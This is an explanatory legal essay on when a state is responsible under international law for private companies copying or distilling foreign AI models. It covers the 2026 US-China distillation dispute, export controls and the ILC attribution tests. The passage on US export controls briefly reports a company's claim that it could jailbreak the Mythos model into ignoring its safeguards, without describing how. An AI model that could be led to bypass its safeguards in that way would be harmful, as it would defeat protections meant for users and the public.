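# State responsibility for derivatives of controlled AI models built by private companies

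## How a private copy of a model becomes a question between states

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes the states it has wronged. A private company that copies a foreign rival's AI model may break a contract, or the criminal law of the country where the rival keeps its servers, without any state having broken international law. The copy becomes a legal matter between states only when the rival's government can show that the company's government has done wrong, either by acting through the company or by failing to stop it.

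Governments have begun to quarrel over such copies. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese government rejected the accusation. No international court has yet decided such a case. The general rules of state responsibility are mostly settled, but they developed through disputes over armed groups, occupied embassies and polluting smelters, so applying them to AI models requires arguing by analogy.

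A controlled model is one whose weights or outputs are restricted by treaty, national law, or the developer's own terms. A derivative is a model made from another model. The source state is the state whose developer built the controlled model, and the home state is the state where the derivative's maker is based.

### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a guide to US export rules by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes them as "the numerical parameters that encode an AI model's intelligence". To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time until its predictions improve, which takes a great deal of computing power. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable chips can then run the model without the developer's help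 or knowledge. Developers who want to keep control therefore leave the weights on their own servers and let customers send questions and receive answers over the internet. A model kept this way is closed-weight, while a model whose file the developer publishes is open-weight.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training. An engineer takes the finished weights and adjusts them further with a smaller set of chosen examples, such as legal drafting or computer code. The result is a new file that keeps most of what the old one could do. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, but the customer never receives the file. Because fine-tuning requires the weights, an outsider can fine-tune a closed-weight model on its own machines only if someone first steals or leaks them.

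In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model's responses to many questions, and needs only those responses to do it. A Reuters investigation of November 2026, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), described a small case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The product is a derivative of both o1 and Qwen. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so the researchers could fine-tune it freely, and they took nothing from o1 except text that OpenAI's servers had sent out. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because developers can get repeated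 use out of one expensive query. Distillation can carry selected skills into a smaller system, but it cannot reproduce everything that a leading model can do, and it still requires advanced chips.

Legally, the two techniques start from very different facts. An outsider who fine-tunes a closed-weight model starts with a stolen or leaked file, and every legal system has some law against theft. Distillation may start with an ordinary paid account. In that case the developer sends the answers itself and keeps everything it had. At most, the customer has broken a promise about how it would use the answers.

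### Who restricts a model, and whom the restriction binds

A treaty control would exist if states had promised one another to keep certain weights or outputs from certain recipients. The home state, as a party, would then owe that duty directly to the other parties. No such treaty covered the models in the 2026 dispute.

National export law, by contrast, binds the people and companies that the enacting state can reach, not foreign governments. US law on model weights has gone back and forth since the beginning of 2025, so any claim about "export-controlled weights" needs a date. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, created a control on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new control-list entry, 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations. Exporters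 would need a license for every destination unless an exception applied, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The rule also covered one kind of derivative. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, foreign-made weights that fell under the entry would stay under it after fine-tuning.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would not, and it formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the deleted provisions.

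Between the announcement and the deletion, the United States briefly placed two models made by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the control on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a letter to the company on June 12, 2026. It applied to every foreign person, including those inside the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing an administration official, that the department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, or get it to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

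The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had never treated remote access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that support the opposite of the letter's position. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to have the directive set aside. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a group of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, in a further letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable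 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that the conditions included a commitment by Anthropic to detect and address security risks proactively.

In December 2026, the US control list has no entry for model weights as such. Commerce can still tell an individual company by letter that it needs a license, and it may do so again. Export law covers a model's outputs even less than its weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) notes that for years BIS held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server, without downloading it or receiving any code, receives no export. The November rule narrows that position for computing power that Chinese companies and some others rent in data centers abroad. On its face, the rule does not make a hosted model's answers exports.

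That leaves the developer's own terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids customers to train competing systems without its permission. These terms are contracts between the developer and the customer. If the customer breaks them, the developer can close the account or sue, but the customer's government is not a party to them.

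### The two elements of a wrongful act

The general rules are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (the ILC Articles), which the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, adopted with a commentary. International courts treat most of the ILC Articles, which are not a treaty, as a statement of customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

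The Commission built the ILC Articles on a distinction between primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out what a state must or must not do, such as leave foreign embassies undisturbed or keep a tariff below an agreed rate. Where a primary rule exists, secondary rules determine whose conduct counts as the state's, how long a breach lasts, what the state must do to repair it and how the injured state may react. The ILC Articles contain only secondary rules, so they do not prohibit copying AI models or any other conduct. A government that wants to rely on them must find a primary rule elsewhere.

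Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct consisting of an action or an omission

- is attributable to the state under international law, and
- breaches an international obligation of that state.

Both elements are necessary. Damage is not a separate element, although a particular primary rule may require it. The Commission preferred *fait* to *acte* in the French term for the wrong because so many wrongs consist of doing nothing, and it explained that the English "act" also covers omissions.

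Under Article 3 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law (2001), international law alone determines whether a state's act is wrongful. A home state therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that its own law allows distillation. Likewise, the source state cannot treat a violation of its export regulations, still less of a company's terms of use, as another state's breach of international law. Under Article 13, a state's act breaches an international obligation only if the obligation bound that state at the time of the act.

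Attribution, the first element of Article 2, starts from a rule that favors the home state. The conduct of private persons is not treated as the conduct of the state, even if they are its nationals or companies registered there. The rule exists partly to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organization and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. It is settled, and it applies to AI companies as it does to other private companies.

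A state can still become responsible in connection with a private copy in two ways. First, the company's act may count as the state's own. This happens if the company is part of the government or exercises public powers, if the state instructed or controlled the copying, or if the state adopted the copying afterwards. For control, the International Court of Justice requires "effective control" of the specific operation. Second, the state may be responsible for its own omission, if its officials had a duty to prevent or stop what the company was doing and did not make the effort required by due diligence, the legal standard of care. Lawyers usually illustrate the difference with an embassy. If a crowd of private citizens storms it, the seizure is not in itself the host state's act, but the host state is responsible if its police had a duty to protect the building and stood by.

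A source state that wants to attribute the company's copying to the home state has to prove a link between company and government, usually from outside and against a denial. It must then name a rule that forbids the home state itself to copy a model. A source state that complains of an omission has no trouble with attribution, since ministries and regulators are plainly organs of the state, but it must name a rule that obliged them to act. That rule may come from custom or from a treaty in which states have undertaken to police private firms.

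### Company L and model M

Suppose company L, a private AI developer in home state H, makes a derivative of model M. M is a closed-weight model that another company built in source state S and keeps on servers there. L either acquires M's stolen weights and fine-tunes them, or collects M's answers and trains its own model on them. At first, the only restriction on M is its developer's terms of use. The legal result can change if S adds an export control, or if H and S both belong to a treaty that covers models like M.

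What L does with M breaks down into four acts: acquiring, training, releasing, and later use by others.

Acquiring is the act closest to S. In the fine-tuning version, L, a criminal who sells to L, or an intelligence service of H copies a file from a computer on S's territory, and attribution depends on which of them did it. In the distillation version, L's staff send questions to M and store the replies. No one has entered a computer without permission, though L may have broken the terms of its access.

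L trains the model on its own machines, either in H or in a data center it rents elsewhere. Nothing leaves S or happens there at this stage. If L trains in H, training is the easiest of the four acts for H to regulate. It also looks the most like ordinary business.

Releasing means that L sells access to the derivative or publishes its weights. As Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the developer loses control of weights once they are public. H may order L to take the file down, but other people will already have copies, so publication is close to irreversible. If H has a duty to prevent harm from an open-weight derivative, it must therefore act mostly before the release.

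The later user may have no connection to L or H. Suppose a criminal group in a third state downloads the derivative and uses it to break into hospital networks in S. The damage is now much more serious than lost revenue, but H's connection to it is much weaker.

Timing is another reason for keeping the acts separate. If H joins a treaty on controlled models after L has finished training but before the release, Article 13 rules out any claim under that treaty about the acquisition or the training, but the release could still put H in breach.

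### The dispute of 2026

The American position took shape in July 2026, when US officials accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make its own model, Kimi K3. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemns "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the US register of foreign companies to which exporters may not sell without a license. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, another supposed victim, was more cautious at the time, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems.

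That same month, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Americans raised the collection of outputs from leading US models and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to one US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that did constitute such theft, but made no concrete commitments. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to Reuters' questions. If these accounts are accurate, the meeting has some legal weight because it shows that China had been told of the US concerns by July at the latest.

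On September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the accusation formal in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to the scale of the extraction and to unauthorized access in violation of the American developers' terms of use.

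The agencies said little about the Chinese state's role, only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is weak evidence for attributing the companies' conduct to China. "Likely" is an intelligence judgment that a court would want to see supported, and awareness falls far short of instruction or control. Awareness could count for more in a claim about omission, meaning that China failed to stop the companies, since a state can hardly have a duty to stop something it does not know about, and the agencies think China probably did know.

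Some of the details would also need correcting before they went to a tribunal. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, both after that period had ended, and R1 first came out in January 2025. Later versions of V3 may explain the entries, but the stated dates do not fit. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive license. Proving a particular act by a particular company would take much more work than a security advisory, although these problems do not show that the main allegation is false.

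China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day that the allegations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and it had already said in July that many US companies distilled Chinese models. Its spokesperson promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. The law of state responsibility uses "countermeasure" more narrowly, for an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may commit to make a wrongdoing state comply. The ministry did not say that it meant the word in that sense, and many forms of trade retaliation are lawful anyway.

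The two governments are closer on principle than their language suggests. Both accept distillation as a practice and, if the report from Chengdu is right, both accept that some ways of obtaining a model's outputs could be theft. They disagree about what happened and about where theft begins. But neither "theft" nor "violation of terms of use" refers to an obligation that China owes the United States. The developers had restricted these models by contract, but no treaty did. The one US export control that applied to them changes little. Fable 5, which the agencies say Moonshot distilled for Kimi K3, was under Lutnick's order for eighteen days in June. Anthropic had switched the model off for all users during that time, so Moonshot presumably collected its data before or after.

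The best public evidence on what Beijing asked of its companies comes from Reuters, whose reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. They found that a policy package on AI in manufacturing, which eight government agencies published in January 2026, includes guidance supporting model training, fine-tuning and distillation. They found no instruction in the government documents to distill American models. Public documents cannot rule out private instructions, but on this evidence the Chinese state promoted distillation and left companies to choose which models to distill. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the developers' work described it as one factor alongside engineering,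 algorithms, data and model design.

The dispute has stayed in diplomatic channels. In September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they spoke warmly but did not settle the disputes over AI chips and export controls.

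## When the company counts as part of the state

If the maker of a derivative is part of its home state, the source state does not have to prove that a minister ordered the training run. A state is responsible for whatever its own parts do in an official capacity. Under the ILC Articles, those parts are the state's organs (Article 4) and people and entities outside the state that hold public powers (Article 5). Article 7 keeps the state responsible even when they disobey it. An ordinary commercial AI lab falls outside all three articles. The difficult cases are state-owned companies, universities and firms that do some public work.

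### Organs of the state

Under Article 4, as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, the "conduct of any State organ shall be considered an act of that State". The rule covers legislative, executive, judicial and any other functions, officials of every rank, and regional as well as central government. The article's second paragraph adds that an organ "includes" any person or entity with that status under the state's internal law.

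Ministries, courts, police forces and provincial governments are all state organs, and the International Law Commission treats the commercial character of an organ's act as irrelevant to attribution. Suppose home state H's ministry of industry opens a paid account with model M's developer, collects M's answers and uses them to train a model for its own staff. The distillation is H's act, even though buying access is commercial. It is not yet wrongful under international law, because even a ministry that ignores the developer's terms of use has only broken a contract.

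Official advice to industry also counts as state conduct, whether or not it breaches an obligation. The Commission gives the example of administrative guidance to the private sector. On that basis, the January 2026 policy package supporting distillation is an act of China, but the training runs of companies that followed it are not, at least under Article 4.

H's law registers company L as a private firm, so S would have to argue that the registration is misleading. The word "includes" allows this argument. A state cannot escape responsibility for a de facto organ, a body that really acts as its organ, by denying it that status. The Commission looks at practice as well as statute.

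### Complete dependence

The test for a de facto organ comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about the contras, rebels Washington backed against Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized one contra force, the FDN. A former FDN leader testified that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's political leadership and general staff. The Court still refused to treat the contras as an organ of the United States. By Nicaragua's own account, they kept fighting after October 1984, when US military aid was no longer authorized. The Court accepted that the contras had depended completely on that aid in the early years and that the power to cut it off gave Washington a potential for control, but it lacked enough evidence of how far Washington had used that potential.

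In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice (2007) applied the test to the Bosnian Serb army, which had carried out the massacres at Srebrenica in July 1995. Under paragraph 392, a court may equate a group with a state organ if the group acts in "complete dependence" on the state and is ultimately just its instrument. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, states could escape responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence was fictitious. The Court called such a finding exceptional. Belgrade had paid some of the army's officers, and without Yugoslav support the Bosnian Serbs could not have conducted their most significant operations. But their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which the Court took as evidence of a limited but real margin of independence.

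A typical AI lab is much more independent than that. It raises money from investors who expect a return, hires its own managers, competes with other labs in the same country and decides which models to train. The usual kinds of state help, such as cheap electricity or government contracts, are far less than what the contras received. Even a lab that could train its best models only on a state-run computing cluster would be in roughly the same position as the Bosnian Serb army. It would rely on the state for its most important operations but still make choices of its own.

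L would qualify only if the facts were quite different, for example, if H's science ministry were its only source of money, appointed its managers, chose its research targets and overruled the managers from day to day. Tribunals that hear foreign investors' claims against states have looked for similar signs. In *Almås v. Poland*, the arbitrators considered whether a Polish agricultural property agency performed core governmental functions, took daily direction from central government or lacked all operational autonomy, and they concluded that it was not a de facto organ. The tribunal in *Flemingo DutyFree v. Poland* reached the opposite result for the state airports enterprise, giving much weight to a transport ministry official's declaration that the enterprise operated within the ministry's structure. A similar declaration about L would help S's case more than a long list of subsidies.

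The threshold is high partly because crossing it would make H responsible for everything L did in its official capacity, including projects that no minister had heard of. The date also matters, since the Court examined the relationship as it stood in July 1995 and not in the years before. If L began as a ministry project and later sold shares to private investors, a court would look at L as it was when it acquired M's weights or collected M's answers.

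### Public powers in private hands

Article 5 covers an entity that is not an organ but is "empowered by the law of that State to exercise elements of the governmental authority". Its conduct counts as the state's only if it "is acting in that capacity in the particular instance". S would therefore have to prove that H's law gave L a public power and that L was using that power when it acted. S would not have to prove that H controlled the act, since an entity may have full discretion over how it uses its power.

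The International Law Commission illustrates the rule with private security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. Its clearest example is a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible when the company's officers use those powers, but not when the company sells tickets or buys rolling stock.

The Commission did not define governmental authority, because societies differ about what belongs to government. It looked instead to the content of the powers, how the state conferred them, their purpose and how far the holder is accountable to government. It did require that internal law specifically authorize the conduct as an exercise of public authority, and permission under the general regulation of society is not enough. A statute that allows companies to distil foreign models, or a national strategy that urges them to, therefore does not bring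 L within Article 5. In *Tulip Real Estate v. Turkey*, an investor relied on a real estate trust's preferential treatment over construction permits and land purchases, but the tribunal answered that this gave the trust no governmental authority over anyone. Fast-track permits for L's data centers would likewise give L no governmental authority.

L could meet the test if H made it an inspector. Suppose a statute lets L examine any model on sale in H and compel the seller to hand over the weights. L uses this power against M's local distributor and keeps a copy. Acquiring the weights is then H's act. Fine-tuning them afterwards for L's own product looks more like the railway's ticket sales, and S would find it harder to attribute to H.

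### Disobedient officials

Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs and entities with public powers do in their official capacity, even if the organ or entity "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". The state therefore cannot defend itself against an accusation of theft by replying, as governments often do, that the culprit broke the rules. Spain gave the practical reason in 1898, which was that in most cases nobody could prove whether an agent had acted on orders.

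In the leading case, *Caire*, two Mexican officers tried and failed to extort money from a French national, then took him to their barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means available to them only because of it. The rule does not cover purely private conduct. In *Mallén*, another claims commission separated two acts by the same official and attributed to the state only the one he committed in his official capacity, though abusively.

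Suppose H's safety regulator requires M's developer to deposit its weights before selling access in H, and an official copies the file for L in return for a bribe. The official could reach the file only through their position, so the copying is H's act even though it is a crime under H's own law. The Commission lists bribe-taking among the conduct that Article 7 covers. But L is still a private company, and its later fine-tuning does not become H's act just because a corrupt official supplied the weights. If the same official, while off duty, broke into the developer's server in S with a guessed password, the theft would probably be a private act.

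### State ownership and the public-body test

State shareholding is easy to document but proves little by itself. The International Law Commission starts from the rule that international law treats a company as separate from its owners, unless the company is a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion. The same rule applies when the state founded the company, even by a special law. In *SEDCO v. National Iranian Oil Company* (1987), one of the Commission's examples, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals have attributed a state company's conduct to the state where the company was exercising public powers, or where the state had used its ownership to bring about a particular outcome.

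Trade law has a more detailed test. The World Trade Organization's agreement on subsidies, the SCM Agreement, covers support from "a government or any public body". In *US – Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties (China)* (2011), the United States had imposed duties on Chinese steel pipe, tires and woven sacks to offset alleged subsidies, some of them from state-owned enterprises and banks. According to the commentary *The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"* (2011), the United States argued that a public body is any entity that a government controls, while China argued that the term covers only entities that exercise authority vested in them for governmental functions.

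The panel that first heard the case agreed with the United States, but the WTO Appellate Body reversed it on appeal, holding that a public body must possess, exercise or be vested with governmental authority. A statute need not confer that authority expressly. Evidence that a government has many formal means of controlling an entity, and has used them in a meaningful way, may support an inference that the entity exercises governmental authority. Majority shareholding alone does not show even meaningful control. Mondaq's *WTO Appellate Body Issues Ruling on US Definitive Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties* reports that the evidence was insufficient to treat the state-owned enterprises as public bodies but sufficient for the state-owned banks.

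The Appellate Body said that its reading coincided with the essence of Article 5, but it left open how far that article reflects customary law. The United States had argued that the fine distinctions in Articles 5 to 8 were still contested. The two tests also differ in ways that matter for AI companies. In trade law, the result depends largely on how the entity is classified, and once it is a public body, its financial contributions count as the state's. Article 5 instead requires a link to the particular conduct. The Appellate Body was also willing to infer authority from practice, whereas the Commission requires specific authorization in internal law. If a tariff case established that a Chinese AI company was a public body, S could use the finding as evidence of close ties, but would still have to show that the company was exercising public authority when it distilled a model.

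Some details of the trade test have remained unsettled. In May 2012 the US Commerce Department wrote a memorandum on which Chinese entities met the test. China later filed it as its first exhibit in another dispute, according to the exhibit list in a 2019 WTO report. A dissenting member of the WTO Appellate Body (2019) thought the criteria still needed clarifying.

### Small shareholdings, party committees and intelligence laws

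Suppose a state fund buys 1 percent of L and receives a seat on its board. If a majority stake does not make a company a public body, a 1 percent stake cannot do so either, and the size of the holding is not decisive under Article 5. However, a director who can veto products gives H a means of control, and S would want minutes showing that the director used it to push the copying through. Those minutes would be evidence of direction or control under Article 8, but they would not make L an organ of H.

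Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for Communist Party organizations to operate inside them. There is a serious argument that the Party's leading bodies are organs of the Chinese state, since the Commission looks at practice as well as legal titles, and in practice those bodies have great authority over government. The argument is much harder to extend to a committee of employees in a software company. S would have to show that the committee acted for the state, and that it decided on the distillation or at least had the power to. Under the WTO test, a committee is one sign of control among others. A court would still want proof that the control was real, and a committee that only organizes lectures and charity drives provides almost none.

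China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, but this does not bring L under Article 5, which requires a power rather than a duty. The duty also falls on everyone, and the Commission excludes from Article 5 laws that confer powers on citizens or residents generally. As evidence of dependence, the law resembles Washington's power to cut off the contras' aid. It shows that the government could make L help, but S would still need to prove that it did. If an intelligence service has called on L to obtain M's weights, the case for attribution is much stronger, but it rests on the request and not on L's status.

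### Should the tests be wider?

*Attribution in International Law* (2024), a chapter in a book on states and firms, describes these rules as underinclusive and beginning to look outdated. It points to two trends. Governments have outsourced public functions such as prison management, immigration and education to private firms, which reduces state control and potentially state responsibility. Meanwhile, power has become concentrated in state-owned enterprises, some of which now invest around the world.

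The argument is especially strong in a state-directed economy. A government that controls credit, licenses and senior careers may not need to give orders, because managers can work out what it wants. This leaves few records that a foreign government could obtain. The United States made a related point in the 2011 WTO case, arguing that a control test prevents governments from using companies to do what they could not lawfully do themselves. The Court had the same concern about fictitious independence in paragraph 392 of *Bosnia v. Serbia*, although it responded with a very strict test.

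A looser test would be hard to limit. If a party committee, a small state shareholding and a duty to assist the intelligence services were enough, nearly every sizeable firm in China would be a state actor, whatever its business. The Appellate Body warned that too broad a reading would let investigators treat entities with "any connection to government" as public bodies, without examining whether the government had directed anything. A looser test could also cover American companies. US law compels some communications companies to assist with surveillance, and Anthropic switched off two models after Lutnick's order, but few people would consider Anthropic an organ of the United States.

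The reply seems stronger on organs. A state can still be responsible for a private company's act if it directed the act, or for its own failure to stop it, so courts do not need to treat whole companies as organs to reach serious cases. The criticism is stronger against Article 5. A government that hands over public work informally may escape the rule because no law specifically confers the power. Inferring authority from sustained practice, as the Appellate Body has been willing to do, would fill that gap without covering every firm with official connections. For now this is only a proposal for Article 5, and a court applying the ILC Articles as they stand would probably still require a law that confers the power.

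### A university, a state laboratory and a licensed custodian

Whether a public university counts as part of the state depends on how the country organizes it. In some countries, a university is a government agency and its professors are civil servants. If they distill a model as part of their jobs, the distillation is the state's act under Article 4, even if no official outside the university knew of it. A university with separate legal personality can still be part of the state. The International Law Commission notes that many legal systems divide the state into distinct legal persons, but international law treats it as a unity.

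Elsewhere, a university is an autonomous public corporation that appoints its own staff and sets its own research program. That autonomy is strong evidence against complete dependence on the state, so attribution would have to rest on Article 5. Such a university may hold some public powers, perhaps over the award of recognized degrees, but training a language model doesn't exercise them, since any private lab can do it, and so the distillation would not be attributable. It is therefore unclear whether China is responsible for the work of the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who used o1's answers to train Qwen. Public funding would not make their work China's act. A court would have to examine the university's position in Chinese law and practice, and check that the researchers were acting for the university and not, say, for a company that one of them had founded.

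A state research laboratory is usually a simpler case. If it is a department of a ministry or part of the armed forces, it is an organ, and so is a laboratory within a provincial government. The Commission cites a case in which Italy was held responsible for a decree of the region of Sicily despite the region's autonomy. A laboratory with its own legal personality could still be a de facto organ if a ministry pays for everything, assigns its projects and directs its daily work. Under Article 7, if the ministry forbids the use of foreign models' outputs and a team distils M anyway to meet a deadline, the distillation is still H's act. Attribution depends on who acted, not on who built the model, so if the laboratory gives its derivative to L, the transfer is H's act, but L's decision to sell access to it is L's own.

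The licensed custodian is the hardest of these cases. Suppose states H and S agree by treaty that H will keep a copy of model M's weights for safety testing, which makes M a treaty-controlled model. H licenses company L by statute to hold the copy. L then fine-tunes the weights without permission and sells the result.

If the license only allows L to store the file under security conditions, H is regulating a private activity, as a state does when it permits a pharmacy to stock morphine. L exercises no public authority by storing the file, so Article 5 does not apply. Neither does Article 7, which covers only organs and holders of public powers. L's breach of its license is private misconduct, and S would have to complain of H's own poor supervision or H's failure to keep its promise under the treaty.

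If the statute gives L a public function, L's conduct as custodian is attributable to H even when L disobeys the rules. The statute might, for example, let L decide who may test the weights, inspect those users and seize unauthorized copies. Both governments would have a reasonable argument about whether the fine-tuning is also attributable to H. S could rely on *Caire*, because L had access to the weights only through its public role. H could cite the railway company example, because building a product for sale is L's ordinary business.

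No court has ruled on such facts, but L's acts probably need to be assessed separately. When L uses its custodian's credentials to take the weights out of secure storage, it abuses the power H gave it, and that act should count as H's. Training and selling the derivative are commercial acts, and attributing them to H would stretch Article 5. Repeated misuse would help S. The Commission observes that where misuse is systematic or recurrent, it may not be necessary to distinguish official from private conduct, since the state knew or ought to have known of the misuse and should have taken steps to prevent it.

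## When the state instructs, controls or later adopts the copying

Governments sometimes act through private contractors, volunteers sent abroad and companies that have no official status. Article 8 of the ILC Articles attributes a company's conduct to a state if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 11 covers conduct that the state had no part in at the time but later adopted as its own.

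Both articles apply to particular acts, so S may be able to attribute L's training run to H but not L's acquisition of M or release of the derivative.

### Instructions, direction and control

According to the Commission's commentary, proof of any one of the three terms in Article 8 is enough, provided that it relates to the conduct S complains of.

The simplest case is instructions, where an official asks L to do something and L does it because of the request. The commentary gives the example of a government that recruits private people as auxiliaries to its own forces or sends them on missions abroad. The work need not be governmental in character, and L still acts on instructions if it was legally free to refuse. If a ministry emails L asking it to reproduce M's coding ability from M's answers, and L does so, the distillation is H's act. A request by telephone would have the same effect,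 though S would find it much harder to prove.

The commentary also refers to conduct that a state has "authorized". Its examples all involve people whom a state recruited, instigated or sent, so permission alone is not enough. H does not authorize L's business in this sense just by granting a permit for a data center.

Direction involves continuing guidance. In its commentary on Article 17, which deals with one state directing another, the Commission explained that "directs" means actual direction of an operative kind, not incitement or suggestion, and that "controls" means domination, which is more than oversight or influence. If the words have the same sense in Article 8, an official who tells L's engineers each week which of M's abilities to target next is directing them, but a minister who tells a conference that the country's labs must catch up with M is not.

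Suppose H's ministry asks L to collect M's answers through ordinary paid accounts, but L breaks into the developer's server instead. Article 7, which makes a state responsible for the acts of disobedient officials, does not cover a private contractor. The Commission would ask whether the break-in was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A state that gives lawful instructions to a private agent does not generally take on the risk that the agent will carry them out unlawfully, so H would have a good defense. H would lose that defense if it had effective control of L's collection work, because conduct under a state's effective control remains attributable to the state even when the agent ignores a particular order.

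### Effective control and overall control

The effective control test comes from paragraph 115 of *Nicaragua v. United States*. Nicaragua argued that the United States was responsible for the contras' violations of humanitarian law. The Court held that even general control over a force that depended heavily on the United States would not show that the United States had directed or enforced those acts. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own planning, direction and support. In a separate opinion, Judge Roberto Ago, who had earlier led the Commission's work on state responsibility, considered a contra's act attributable only if US authorities had specifically charged him with that act or with a particular task.

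The Yugoslavia tribunal took a looser view in *Tadić* (1999). Some of the charges against Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, depended on whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict, which depended on Yugoslavia's relationship with the Bosnian Serb forces. For an organized military group, the tribunal's Appeals Chamber required only "overall control", meaning that the state not only finances and equips the group but also helps to plan and supervise its military operations. The state is then responsible for the group's acts whether or not it ordered each of them. Otherwise, the Chamber reasoned, states could avoid responsibility by pointing to the absence of specific instructions.

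The International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test for attribution in paragraphs 400 to 407 of *Bosnia v. Serbia*. It accepted that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but attribution is a different question, which the Yugoslavia tribunal had not needed to decide because it tried individuals. The Court's main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the test would stretch the connection between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point".

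Suppose H's ministry pays for L's chips, approves its yearly research plan and sends officials to its monthly progress meetings. L's engineers decide on their own to train the next model on M's answers. If overall control were the test, S could attribute the distillation to H by proving the funding, the plan and the meetings, even if no official had heard of the distillation. Under the effective control test, S would also have to show that officials ran the distillation itself, for example by choosing M as the teacher, approving the questions or deciding when to start and stop collecting answers. The useful evidence would be minutes, access logs and purchase orders for the accounts.

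The outcome could then depend largely on what counts as the operation. If officials approve each training run but never ask where the data came from, H may control the training while L alone controls the collection. If a treaty forbids states to acquire M's outputs, S would then have proof that H controlled the training, but not the forbidden acquisition. If the treaty forbids training on those outputs, S has a much better case, because using them was an integral part of a run that H controlled.

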